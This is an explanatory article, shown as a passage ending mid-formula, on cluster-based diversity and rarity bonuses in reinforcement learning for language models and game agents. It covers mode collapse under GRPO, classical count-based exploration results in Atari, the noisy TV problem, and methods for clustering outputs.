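# Cluster-based diversity bonuses in reinforcement learning

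## What is a diversity bonus, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A diversity bonus is an extra reward that a model receives in training when its output differs from other outputs. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers rewarded game-playing programs for reaching rarely seen situations before they tried similar methods on language models. In the cluster-based form, the training program sorts outputs into clusters of the same kind and gives a larger bonus to an output whose cluster is small or seldom visited. A bonus that grows as visits become fewer is called a rarity bonus.

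The bonus is meant to counter mode collapse, a side effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. A language model can usually solve a problem in more than one way, but training often makes it more reliable while narrowing it to a few kinds of output, even though others would score as well.

### How a model learns from a group of attempts

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each text it might write. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the basic loop, in which the policy writes completions, a scorer grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights. Each complete sampled output is called a rollout. The scorer may be a verifier, which in mathematics can be a short program that returns a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

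Each rollout then needs a number that says how strongly to make it more or less likely. This is its advantage, and it measures how far the rollout did better or worse than average. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates that average with a second network comparable in size to the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

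A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward and A is its advantage, which is the same for every word in the rollout. If the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Why equal credit narrows a model

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem. Six reach the right answer by a common method, one reaches it by a rare method, and one is wrong. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33.

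| Kind of rollout | Number | Reward each | Advantage each | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common method | 6 | 1 | +0.38 | +2.27 |
| Correct, rare method | 1 | 1 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

The seven correct rollouts get identical credit, but the common method receives six times as much in total as the rare one, only because the policy sampled it six times as often. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) shows that if a share ρ of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1−ρ)/ρ), and a correct method's total is that advantage times the number of rollouts that use it. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per method, a single update shifts the log-odds between two correct methods in proportion to the difference in their rollout counts, which is five in this example.

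Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a policy that always gives one correct answer and a policy that spreads evenly over every correct answer both reach the maximum reward, so the training objective favors neither. Sampling favors whichever method starts slightly ahead, because that method appears more often, earns more credit and so becomes more likely. Once a method's probability falls well below one divided by the group size, most groups contain no example of it. For example, a method the policy uses 1 percent of the time appears in about 8 percent of groups of eight rollouts. In the other groups it earns no credit, and it becomes less likely as the methods that do earn credit gain probability.

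Lochab and colleagues studied the process in a toy setting with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability exactly. The output that started with the highest probability came to dominate. When all outputs started with equal probability, chance differences in the first samples determined which one dominated. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO drove visits to the harder-to-reach destination to zero. Both settings are deliberately simple, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect in a large language model.

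### What happens over repeated attempts

People often let a model try a problem many times and keep an attempt that works. The usual measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on average once in eight tries has a pass@1 of 12.5 percent and a pass@8 of about 66 percent.

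Benchmark scores average over problems, so pass@1 can rise while pass@k stalls or falls. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, the model solves the easy one 50 percent of the time and the hard one 2 percent of the time, so pass@1 is 26 percent and pass@256 is above 99 percent. Training raises the easy problem's solve rate to 90 percent and lowers the hard one's to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

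Real models show a milder version. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and tested it on 500 competition problems:

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, % solved | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| After GRPO, % solved | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

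GRPO performs clearly better on a single attempt but worse from eight attempts upward. Longer training made this tradeoff worse. In a standard run, the last 15 of 20 passes over the training set raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the larger Qwen3-14B, with pass@1 up 2.1 points and pass@64 down from 0.667 to 0.633, although the test had only thirty problems, so a single problem would account for that drop.

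A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. A larger number of previously solvable problems were lost, so the average still fell. In other cases pass@k does not fall at all. In *AuXSpec* (2026), where a model learns to write formal specifications for programs, the version trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 256, finishing at 96.3 percent against 85.7. Within 256 attempts, the trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

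### A direct measurement of mode collapse

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. On any one problem, it depends only on the total probability of being right, so a model that stops using nine of ten correct methods can still get a perfect score. The loss matters later, when a new problem needs a dropped method or a user wants several methods to choose from.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, therefore built a benchmark whose verifier reports both whether an answer is right and which right answer it is. One of its five tasks asks for a one-line Python function that returns, for each of four numbers, a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. For 18, 82, 91 and 93 there are four choices for the first number and two for each of the others, so 32 different lists are correct. Each list counts as a separate mode.

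The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on each of the five tasks and measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. This chance fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

This evidence is unusually clean because an exact program decides which answers are the same, without any judgment about wording. But the tasks are artificial, and a different list of divisors is more a different answer than a different line of reasoning. The diversity score also covers only problems with at least two correct answers, so it can change partly because different problems qualify.

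The same team sampled answers from large commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 requests to color a graph correctly, but eight answers to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. The result shows that these models produce a narrow range of answers, but because the team did not train them, it does not show that reinforcement learning is the cause.

A model may also still be able to carry out a method that is missing from its answers. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between failing to start a valid approach and starting it but going wrong. The researchers compare what a model writes freely with what it does when they supply the opening of the approach.

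### Different words, same method

Many training programs make the model more random by adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options for each next word. This can vary the wording without varying the method, as *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. One rollout applies the quadratic formula and writes out √(25 − 24), while another applies the formula and goes straight to (5 ± 1)/2. A word-level measure counts these as diverse, although both use the same method. A rollout that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 uses a different method.

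An entropy reward can also increase randomness among wrong answers. Jin and colleagues tested one on problems that ask for sets of coins adding up to a target. Qwen3-0.6B answered correctly 98.4 percent of the time after plain GRPO, but only 0.02 percent of the time with the entropy reward added. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, adding the reward raised accuracy slightly, from 6.5 to 9.7 percent. The risk arises because entropy rises with variety among wrong answers as well as correct ones. For example, one policy might give two kinds of correct answer 49 and 1 percent of the time, and two kinds of wrong answer 25 percent of the time each. Another might give the two correct kinds 25 percent of the time each, and the two wrong kinds 49 and 1 percent of the time. Both policies are right half the time and have the same total entropy, but only the second has real variety among its correct answers.

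### Clusters and coverage

To reward a different method, the training program must decide which outputs are of the same kind. It can ask a judge model, compare final answers, or use embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and similar texts get nearby lists. With only two numbers per text, two questions about dividing polynomials might sit at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and a question about dice at (0.1, 0.9). The polynomial questions would share a cluster because they are close together. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) represents each mathematics question by 1,024 numbers and assigns it to the nearest of 128 fixed centers. Hu and colleagues warn that embedding distance can also make the quadratic-formula mistake of treating two presentations of one method as different.

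Once outputs have clusters, coverage describes how many clusters a policy reaches and how evenly it spreads over them. Here are three ways to place twelve outputs in four clusters:

| Outputs per cluster | Active clusters | Entropy (bits) | Normalized entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

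Active clusters are those with at least one output. The top and middle rows have the same number of active clusters but different entropy. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the clusters, where p is a cluster's share of the outputs, and it is highest when the shares are equal. Dividing entropy by its maximum gives normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and allows comparison between systems with different numbers of clusters. The Gini coefficient, often used for income, measures inequality, so a lower value means better coverage. Its maximum is 0.75 with four clusters and approaches 1 as the number of clusters grows.

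D'Aliberti and colleagues use the Gini–Simpson index, which is easily confused with a similarly named measure. It is the chance that two random draws belong to different clusters, so a higher value means more variety. For the middle row it is 0.42, equivalent to an even spread over about 1.7 clusters.

All of these measures ignore quality. A policy that spread wrong answers evenly over every cluster would have perfect coverage.

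### Reward plus weight times bonus

Most diversity bonuses are variations on one formula:

total reward = task reward + λ × bonus

The weight λ sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. Some methods multiply the reward by the bonus instead of adding it, or adjust the advantage after GRPO has computed it, but nearly all use a similar coefficient. The bonus can reward only what appears in the rollouts, so it cannot directly bring back an approach that the policy has stopped sampling.

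The eight rollouts from earlier show what happens when the weight λ is too small or too large. Suppose the bonus is one divided by the number of rollouts in the cluster. Each common solution then gets 1/6, while the rare solution and the wrong answer, each alone in its cluster, get 1. With λ at 0.01, the common method still receives about 2.25 in total credit against 0.40 for the rare one, and training narrows the model almost exactly as before. With λ above 1.2, the wrong answer earns a larger total reward than each of the six common correct ones, so training favors an unusual mistake over a common correct solution. A quality gate, a rule that gives the bonus only to outputs that pass a quality test, prevents this failure, but it can't exclude bad outputs that pass the test. d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that a distinct solution can be risky or costly even when it passes the verifier.

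Mishra ran into both problems when training a model to write math questions, even with a gate on difficulty. At the lowest bonus weight, the model kept writing its usual types of question, and at the highest, it produced questions in obscure clusters but fewer good ones.

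## What did rarity bonuses achieve before language models?

Rarity bonuses come from research on programs that must act before they know which actions lead to reward. Researchers proved that a bonus for rarely tried actions leads to near-optimal behavior in small problems. Approximate versions then produced large gains in Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard video game. Other researchers tested the same bonuses across 60 games and found that most of the benefit came from Montezuma's Revenge.

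### Choosing between slot machines

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, in which a player chooses among several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each pull gives one noisy sample of a machine's average. Always pulling the machine with the best average so far is a poor strategy, because a good machine may have started with a few unlucky pulls.

An upper confidence bound ranks each machine by an optimistic estimate instead of its plain average. In the version that Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) describe in *#Exploration*, the player picks the machine a with the largest value of

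r̂(a) + √(2 log t / n(a))

Here r̂(a) is the machine's average payout so far, n(a) is the number of times the player has pulled it, and t is the total number of pulls. Suppose that after 1,000 pulls machine A has averaged 0.60 over 900 pulls and machine B has averaged 0.50 over 100. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.87, so the player tries B again. If B keeps averaging 0.50, its score falls below A's after about 180 more pulls and the player returns to A. The logarithm makes a machine's bonus grow slowly while it goes unpulled, so the player eventually tries every machine again.

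### The 1/√n bonus and its guarantee

In most tasks an action also changes the situation, or state, in which the next action takes place. Strehl and Littman (2008) carried the idea over to such tasks. Their algorithm counts how often the agent, meaning the program that acts and learns, has taken action a in state s, and adds this bonus to the reward:

β / √n(s, a)

The coefficient β is the weight that the previous section called λ. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, show where the bonus enters the calculation of a state's long-run value V:

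V(s) = max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) + β / √n(s, a) ]

R̂ is the average reward observed so far, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each state's value includes the value of the states that follow, so a rarely tried action ten steps away raises the value of every state along the way, and the agent can plan a route to it.

The square root comes from the statistics of averages. With β set to 1, the table compares the bonus with the typical error in an average of rewards that are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

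| Visits (n) | Bonus 1/√n | Alternative bonus 1/n | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The 1/√n bonus shrinks at the same rate as the error in an action's estimated value, so it stays large enough to offset unlucky results. A 1/n bonus shrinks too fast. After 100 visits it is a fifth of the typical error, so an action that looks bad by chance may never be tried again. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng (2009) that no bonus capped at β/n can support the same guarantee.

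The guarantee is that, with high probability, the agent acts almost as well as the best possible policy on all but a limited number of steps, though it may make many mistakes early on. This depends on conditions that large problems rarely meet. The agent must be able to return to the same state and action many times, so that its estimates improve and the bonus fades until the task reward determines its behavior. The rewards or the effects of actions must be unknown at the start, or there is nothing to learn. Tang and colleagues also point out that the algorithm solves the whole planning problem again at every step, which is practical only when there are few states.

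### Counting clusters when no state repeats

A video game almost never shows exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of gray, which still leaves about 10^1593 possible images. An exact count of past appearances would be zero for nearly every screen, so nearly every screen would earn the same maximum bonus.

Tang and colleagues grouped similar screens and counted the groups. Their method works as follows:

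1. Describe the screen as a list of numbers, such as its pixel values.
2. Before training starts, draw k random lists of the same length and keep them fixed.
3. Multiply the screen's numbers by the matching numbers in each random list, add up the products, and keep only the sign of the sum. The k signs form the screen's code, known as a hash code.
4. Add one to that code's count in a table.
5. Add β/√n to the game's reward, where n is the code's count, and update the policy.

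For example, take three screens described by (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and the random lists (1, −1) and (−1, 3). The sums are 0.8 and −0.6 for the first screen, 0.6 and −0.2 for the second, and −0.8 and 2.6 for the third. The first two screens both get the code "plus, minus", so they share a count, while the third gets "minus, plus" and has a separate count.

Screens with the same code form a cluster, which makes this method one of the earliest cluster-based rarity bonuses. Tang and colleagues note that Abel and colleagues (2016) had also counted clusters of states, though not on the standard test problems.

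The number of signs sets how fine the clusters are. Two screens whose lists point in directions 1.8 degrees apart get a different sign from any one random list 1 percent of the time. They therefore share a 16-sign code 85 percent of the time but a 256-sign code only 8 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues measured the effect on average scores in two Atari games, lowering β as the codes grew longer to keep the average bonus about the same:

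| Signs in the code | No bonus | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
| Venture | 121 | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

With 16 signs, there are only 65,536 codes, too few to separate situations that call for different actions. With 512 signs, the codes in Frostbite changed with trivial details of the image, so almost every screen counted as new and the bonus no longer guided the agent toward particular screens.

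A code can have the right fineness and still track the wrong features. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Tang and colleagues wrote a code for this game by hand, using facts from the game's memory such as the room number and the player's position. The agent averaged 5,661 points when the code ignored the enemies and 1,672 when it included their positions. With enemy positions included, the agent could collect bonuses by standing at a distance while the enemies moved, since each new arrangement produced a new code. Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers gave 3,112 points. The researchers concluded that clusters should reflect what matters for solving the task, not just what looks different. The same difficulty arises when the clusters contain texts.

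### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues avoided explicit groups. They trained a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same screen after training on it once more. If the model were simply counting, a screen seen N times out of n would have ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

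N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability ρ of 0.02. If seeing the screen once more raises ρ to 0.0297, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 2. If it raises ρ only to 0.0201, N̂ is about 196, because the model had little left to learn about that screen. The bonus in the Atari experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100.

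Unlike an exact count, a pseudo-count can be high for a screen that has never appeared, provided similar screens have. The researchers checked this in Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so the model has to generalize. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and remained below the pseudo-count for the starting position. That order was correct, since the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers.

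Later work found that pseudo-counts can be much less accurate. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) compared several bonuses with true visit counts in a grid world that the agent saw as images. Pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, a neural density model, gave the same bonus to states with one visit and states with 25, although the second group should have received a fifth as much. The paper's method draws a random +1 or −1 at each visit and trains a network to predict the average draw for each state. The average of n draws has an expected square of 1/n, so its typical size is 1/√n, which is the size the bonus should have in theory. The method makes many draws per visit to reduce noise, and its estimates followed the true counts closely.

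### Early results on Atari games

Before these methods, most published agents scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge and saw few of the 24 rooms on its first level. With the pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to pass through 15 of them within 50 million frames, and one run reached a steady 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The team also trained a different learning algorithm on 60 games, with and without the bonus. The agent failed to score at least 50 percent better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

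Hash counts gave mixed results on the six games that Tang and colleagues chose for their difficulty. The columns differ in whether the hash code is computed from raw pixels, hand-designed features that capture where objects are, or features that a neural network learned.

| Game | No bonus | Pixels | Hand-designed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
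| Frostbite | 2,869 | 4,683 | 3,150 | 5,214 |
| Gravitar | 486 | 468 | 604 | 482 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 238 | 75 |
| Solaris | 2,758 | 2,897 | 1,201 | 4,467 |
| Venture | 121 | 263 | 616 | 445 |

In every game, at least one version beat the agent without a bonus, but no version was best in all of them, and hand-designed features cut the Solaris score by more than half. The bonus's weight also affected the score. In a separate test on Frostbite, the average score over 30 runs per setting rose from 397 without a bonus to 7,849 at a weight of 0.2, then fell to 374 at a weight of 1.6, where the bonus outweighed the game's own reward.

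Other changes made at the same time complicate the early evidence. Bellemare and colleagues had also altered how their agent learned from delayed rewards, which improved scores with or without the bonus. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues found that the altered learning rule itself greatly helped in games with very sparse rewards. They also replaced the original density model with PixelCNN, which gave a higher best score in 52 of 57 games. That comparison is fair because both agents used the altered rule. Their comparison with an agent without a bonus is harder to interpret because that agent used the ordinary rule.

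*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bonus that roughly measures rarity without counting. In random network distillation (RND), a fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the prediction error, which is small for screens like those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. RND beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations and occasionally finished the first level.

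### The re-test on 60 games

By this time, published agents differed in their bonuses, learning algorithms and amounts of training. RND had used 1.97 billion frames, for example, against 100 million for the original pseudo-counts. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore gave every bonus the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames. The comparison agent had no bonus and simply took a random action a small share of the time. These are some of the average scores, with CTS standing for the density model from the original pseudo-count work:

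| Game | No bonus | Pseudo-counts, CTS | Pseudo-counts, PixelCNN | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 11,821 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 3,232 |

All three bonuses raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge to between about six and seven times the score without one, and neither of the newer bonuses clearly beat the original. The next three games in the table were also considered hard to explore, but there the agent without a bonus matched or beat the agents with one. Across all 60 games, gains in some were about as large as losses in others.

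Researchers usually chose the bonus weight by testing on Montezuma's Revenge, which could have made the agents explore too much elsewhere. Taïga and colleagues checked this by tuning two of the methods on five other games, and the overall result did not change. Training for a billion frames didn't help either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

The most likely explanation is that the learning algorithms had improved. Researchers had labeled these games hard because an older algorithm failed at them. Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that sends the agent back to it. If the agent already finds enough reward, a bonus can only hinder it by changing what it is maximizing.

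The re-test used one learning algorithm and one family of games, so bonuses may still help where rewards are scarcer. Lobel and colleagues later tested simulated robots that received a reward only for reaching a goal. Their count bonus beat the same learning algorithm without a bonus on every task, and it beat RND on most of them. Its lead over RND was largest on two tasks where the agent without a bonus never received any reward. On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, however, the bonuses again performed about equally. The highest score on that game in this period, about 400,000 points, came from Go-Explore, a system by Ecoffet and colleagues (2019). It sorts heavily shrunken screens into bins and returns to promising ones to explore from there.

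### The noisy TV problem

Some bonuses can trap an agent in front of something that is endlessly new but useless. The standard example is a television that shows unpredictable images. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built one in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a bonus for surprise instead of rarity. Their agent learns to predict what it will see after each action, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. The bonus fades as the agent learns to predict unfamiliar parts of the world, but it never fades for random images because even a perfect model can't predict them.

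The test used a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents without a bonus never found the reward, while agents with the surprise bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the reward consistently after much longer training. The trap is therefore real, but the researchers had designed the maze to show it and had not seen it in their experiments on ordinary games.

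A count-based bonus shrinks as a state becomes familiar, even if the state appears at random. An agent that finds a hidden room gets a large bonus at first, but after 100 visits a 1/√n bonus has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. If the agent instead watches a television with ten channels, 1,000 random channel changes will show it each channel about 100 times, so the bonus for each also falls to about a tenth. A surprise bonus for the television does not shrink, because the next channel is as hard to guess on the thousandth change as on the first.

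Counting fails when the noise never repeats and the clusters are too fine. If a television shows new static each time and every pattern gets its own cluster, the agent receives the full bonus for every pattern because each counts as a first visit. The bonus fades as usual if all static falls into one cluster. Tang and colleagues' agent that watched enemies move had a similar problem, even though the enemies weren't random.

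| Bonus | Ten channels in random order | Static that never repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, all static in one cluster | Fades | Fades |
| Counts, one cluster per image | Fades | Never fades |
| Error in predicting the next image | Never fades | Never fades |
| RND | Fades | May persist |

RND should handle the ten channels because its second network has to describe only the image now on screen, not predict the next one. The evidence on harder kinds of noise is mixed. In an experiment in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent could watch a noisy television at any point in a maze, and the television produced RND's largest bonuses. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), by contrast, an agent with RND explored all of a small maze despite added noise. When Lobel and colleagues made the outcomes of actions more random in their grid world and in Montezuma's Revenge, performance fell faster with RND than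 with their count bonus.

Another remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error comes from randomness and stop rewarding that part. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tests this in grid mazes with four and six rooms. A noisy television greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary surprise-driven agent visited, but hardly affected the agent that made the correction.

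### Full buckets in molecule design

Chemists ran into a problem closer to mode collapse in language models. A neural network can write molecules as strings of text, and reinforcement learning can train it to write ones that a scoring program rates highly. The network then tends to produce many near-copies of a few good molecules, but chemists need different candidates in case the first ones fail.

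*Memory-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Molecular De Novo Design* (Blaschke et al., 2020) added a memory to the training program that sorts high-scoring molecules into buckets by structure. It can sort them by scaffold, the framework of rings and links that remains when the side chains are removed. While a bucket has room, a new molecule in it keeps its normal score. Once the bucket is full, further molecules of that kind score zero, so the network has to find a different structure to earn any reward.

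This rule is much harsher than a fading bonus. If a bucket already holds 25 molecules, the 26th gets no reward, however good it is. Under a 1/√n bonus, it would keep its full task reward and still receive about a fifth of the original bonus. The harsher rule suits a search for a varied list of candidates, since another near-copy adds little to the list. It suits a language model less well if users will keep asking questions whose common answer is correct.

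The team tested the method on a simple chemical property and on molecules meant to bind to two brain receptors, one for dopamine and one for serotonin. In both cases, the memory produced more molecules with good predicted scores and greater structural variety than ordinary reinforcement learning. A machine learning model predicted whether each molecule would bind, so the tests measured how well the search worked, not whether the molecules would work as drugs.

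Svensson and colleagues (2024) later compared a range of such penalties and bonuses in *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for De Novo Drug Design*. Combining a penalty based on structure with a bonus based on prediction error generally gave more diverse molecules than using either kind alone.

### What does not carry over to language models

The classical guarantee depends on the value of information. One pull of a slot machine gives the player little information about its average payout, so another pull is useful, and the bonus measures how much uncertainty remains. When a language model solves a math problem, the verifier scores the finished answer at once. Writing the same solution again would earn the same score and provide no new information about it. There is still uncertainty about a whole cluster, such as how often a method leads to a correct answer, but a bonus based on cluster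 size does not measure it. The bonus mainly keeps the policy sampling broadly, so that less common methods continue to appear and earn credit.

The fading of the bonus may not carry over to language models either. In the classical setting, counts accumulate throughout training, so the bonus shrinks and the task reward eventually dominates. Many bonuses for language models compare only the handful of rollouts written for one prompt. A method that appears once among eight rollouts gets the same rarity bonus late in training as at the start, even if the policy has used it thousands of times on other prompts. The bonus then permanently changes what training rewards, and the proofs for β/√n don't guarantee that the policy will end up close to the best one for the task.

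When planning, Strehl and Littman's algorithm can also steer an agent toward actions it has never tried, because its value calculation includes them. The hash-count method cannot do this, and Tang and colleagues note that their agent must reach a new state by chance before any bonus can reward it. Rarity bonuses for language models have the same limitation, but it matters less because a language model has already learned many methods from text and usually needs only to avoid losing them, whereas an untrained game-playing agent acts almost at random.

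## How can a training program tell that a text is rare?

Long texts are almost never identical, so a program can't measure rarity by counting exact repeats. It first needs a rule for deciding which texts are of the same kind. Each rule in use misclassifies some texts in its own way, and training increases whatever variety the rule detects, whether or not the designers wanted it.

### Five ways to sort outputs

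| Rule | Main cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Same final answer | Almost none | Joins different methods that reach one answer |
| Judge model groups solutions by method | A second language model reads every group | Mislabels borderline cases |
| Trained classifier compares pairs | Labeled pairs to learn from, then 28 comparisons for eight outputs | Gives verdicts that conflict |
| Nearest of a fixed set of embedding centers | One embedding per output | Forces a new kind into an old cluster |
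| Density clustering | Many stored outputs, sorted again as more arrive | Joins two kinds through a chain of in-between cases |

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) based a bonus on how often each final answer had appeared. If a problem has one right answer, this rule puts every correct solution in the same cluster, so it cannot give a rare correct method a larger bonus than a common one. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, add that the bonus suits only tasks with a small set of distinct outcomes. For example, a short story has no final answer to compare.

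Grouping attempts by their final answers can mislead even when all the answers are wrong. *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the smallest whole number with three different divisors that add up to 2022. The correct answer is 1344. Two attempts wrongly assumed that the number has only three divisors and must be the square of a prime. One finished with 1342 and the other with 1351. A third attempt described a search for any three divisors other than 1, and also finished with 1342. Grouping by final answer would put the third attempt with one of the first two and separate the two that made the same mistake.

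A judge model can look past the answer and the wording, as in Hu and colleagues' method, which groups solutions by strategy. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, checked how far to trust such a judge by having people label 100 stories:

| Label | Two people agree | Judge and person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
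| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |

The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it still disagreed with a person on about one genre label in six.

A trained classifier, like the one in DARLING (Li et al., 2025), only labels pairs of answers as equivalent or not, so the program must then use these labels to group the answers. If the classifier matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, the program has to either put all three in one group or separate a pair that the classifier matched.

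Fixed centers, such as the 128 in Mishra's system for writing math questions, avoid both problems because each output joins the nearest center, but that center can still be far away. *S2-RL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this for images. It trains an image generator to produce a small set of pictures from which another program can learn to label every pixel. For each class of object, such as cars, it places 50 centers among real examples and rewards the generator for reaching rarely visited ones. The more a generated car resembles its nearest center, the more it adds to that center's count. The main part of its rarity reward is scaled by the same similarity, so a car that barely resembles the center earns little for landing there. Adding this reward to two others raised the final accuracy score by 0.4 to 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the size of the image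 set.

Density clustering groups points that are packed closely together with emptier space around them, so it needs no centers chosen in advance. The algorithm HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data and labels isolated points "noise" instead of assigning them to a cluster. A new kind of output can therefore form its own cluster after it has appeared more than once.

### MEDS: penalties for repeated mistakes

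In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published MEDS, a method meant to stop a model from repeating the same errors. It applies density clustering to the model's past mistakes and lowers the reward for common ones. Raising the reward for rare mistakes would have the same effect on the relative rewards of wrong answers. Correct answers keep their full reward, so MEDS does not directly protect rare correct methods.

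MEDS identifies an error from activity inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can calculate after each layer how strongly the model favors a particular next word. This score is a logit. The method works as follows:

1. Sample 16 rollouts for a problem and find the wrong ones with the verifier.
2. For each wrong rollout, take the first word or number of the final answer and record its logit at each of the last 14 layers.
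3. Scale these 14 numbers to a standard length and add them to a memory of past wrong answers to the same problem.
4. Sort the memory into clusters with HDBSCAN. Two similar answers are enough to form a cluster.
5. Subtract a penalty from the reward, based on the size of the rollout's cluster:

penalty = min(α log(size + 1), β)

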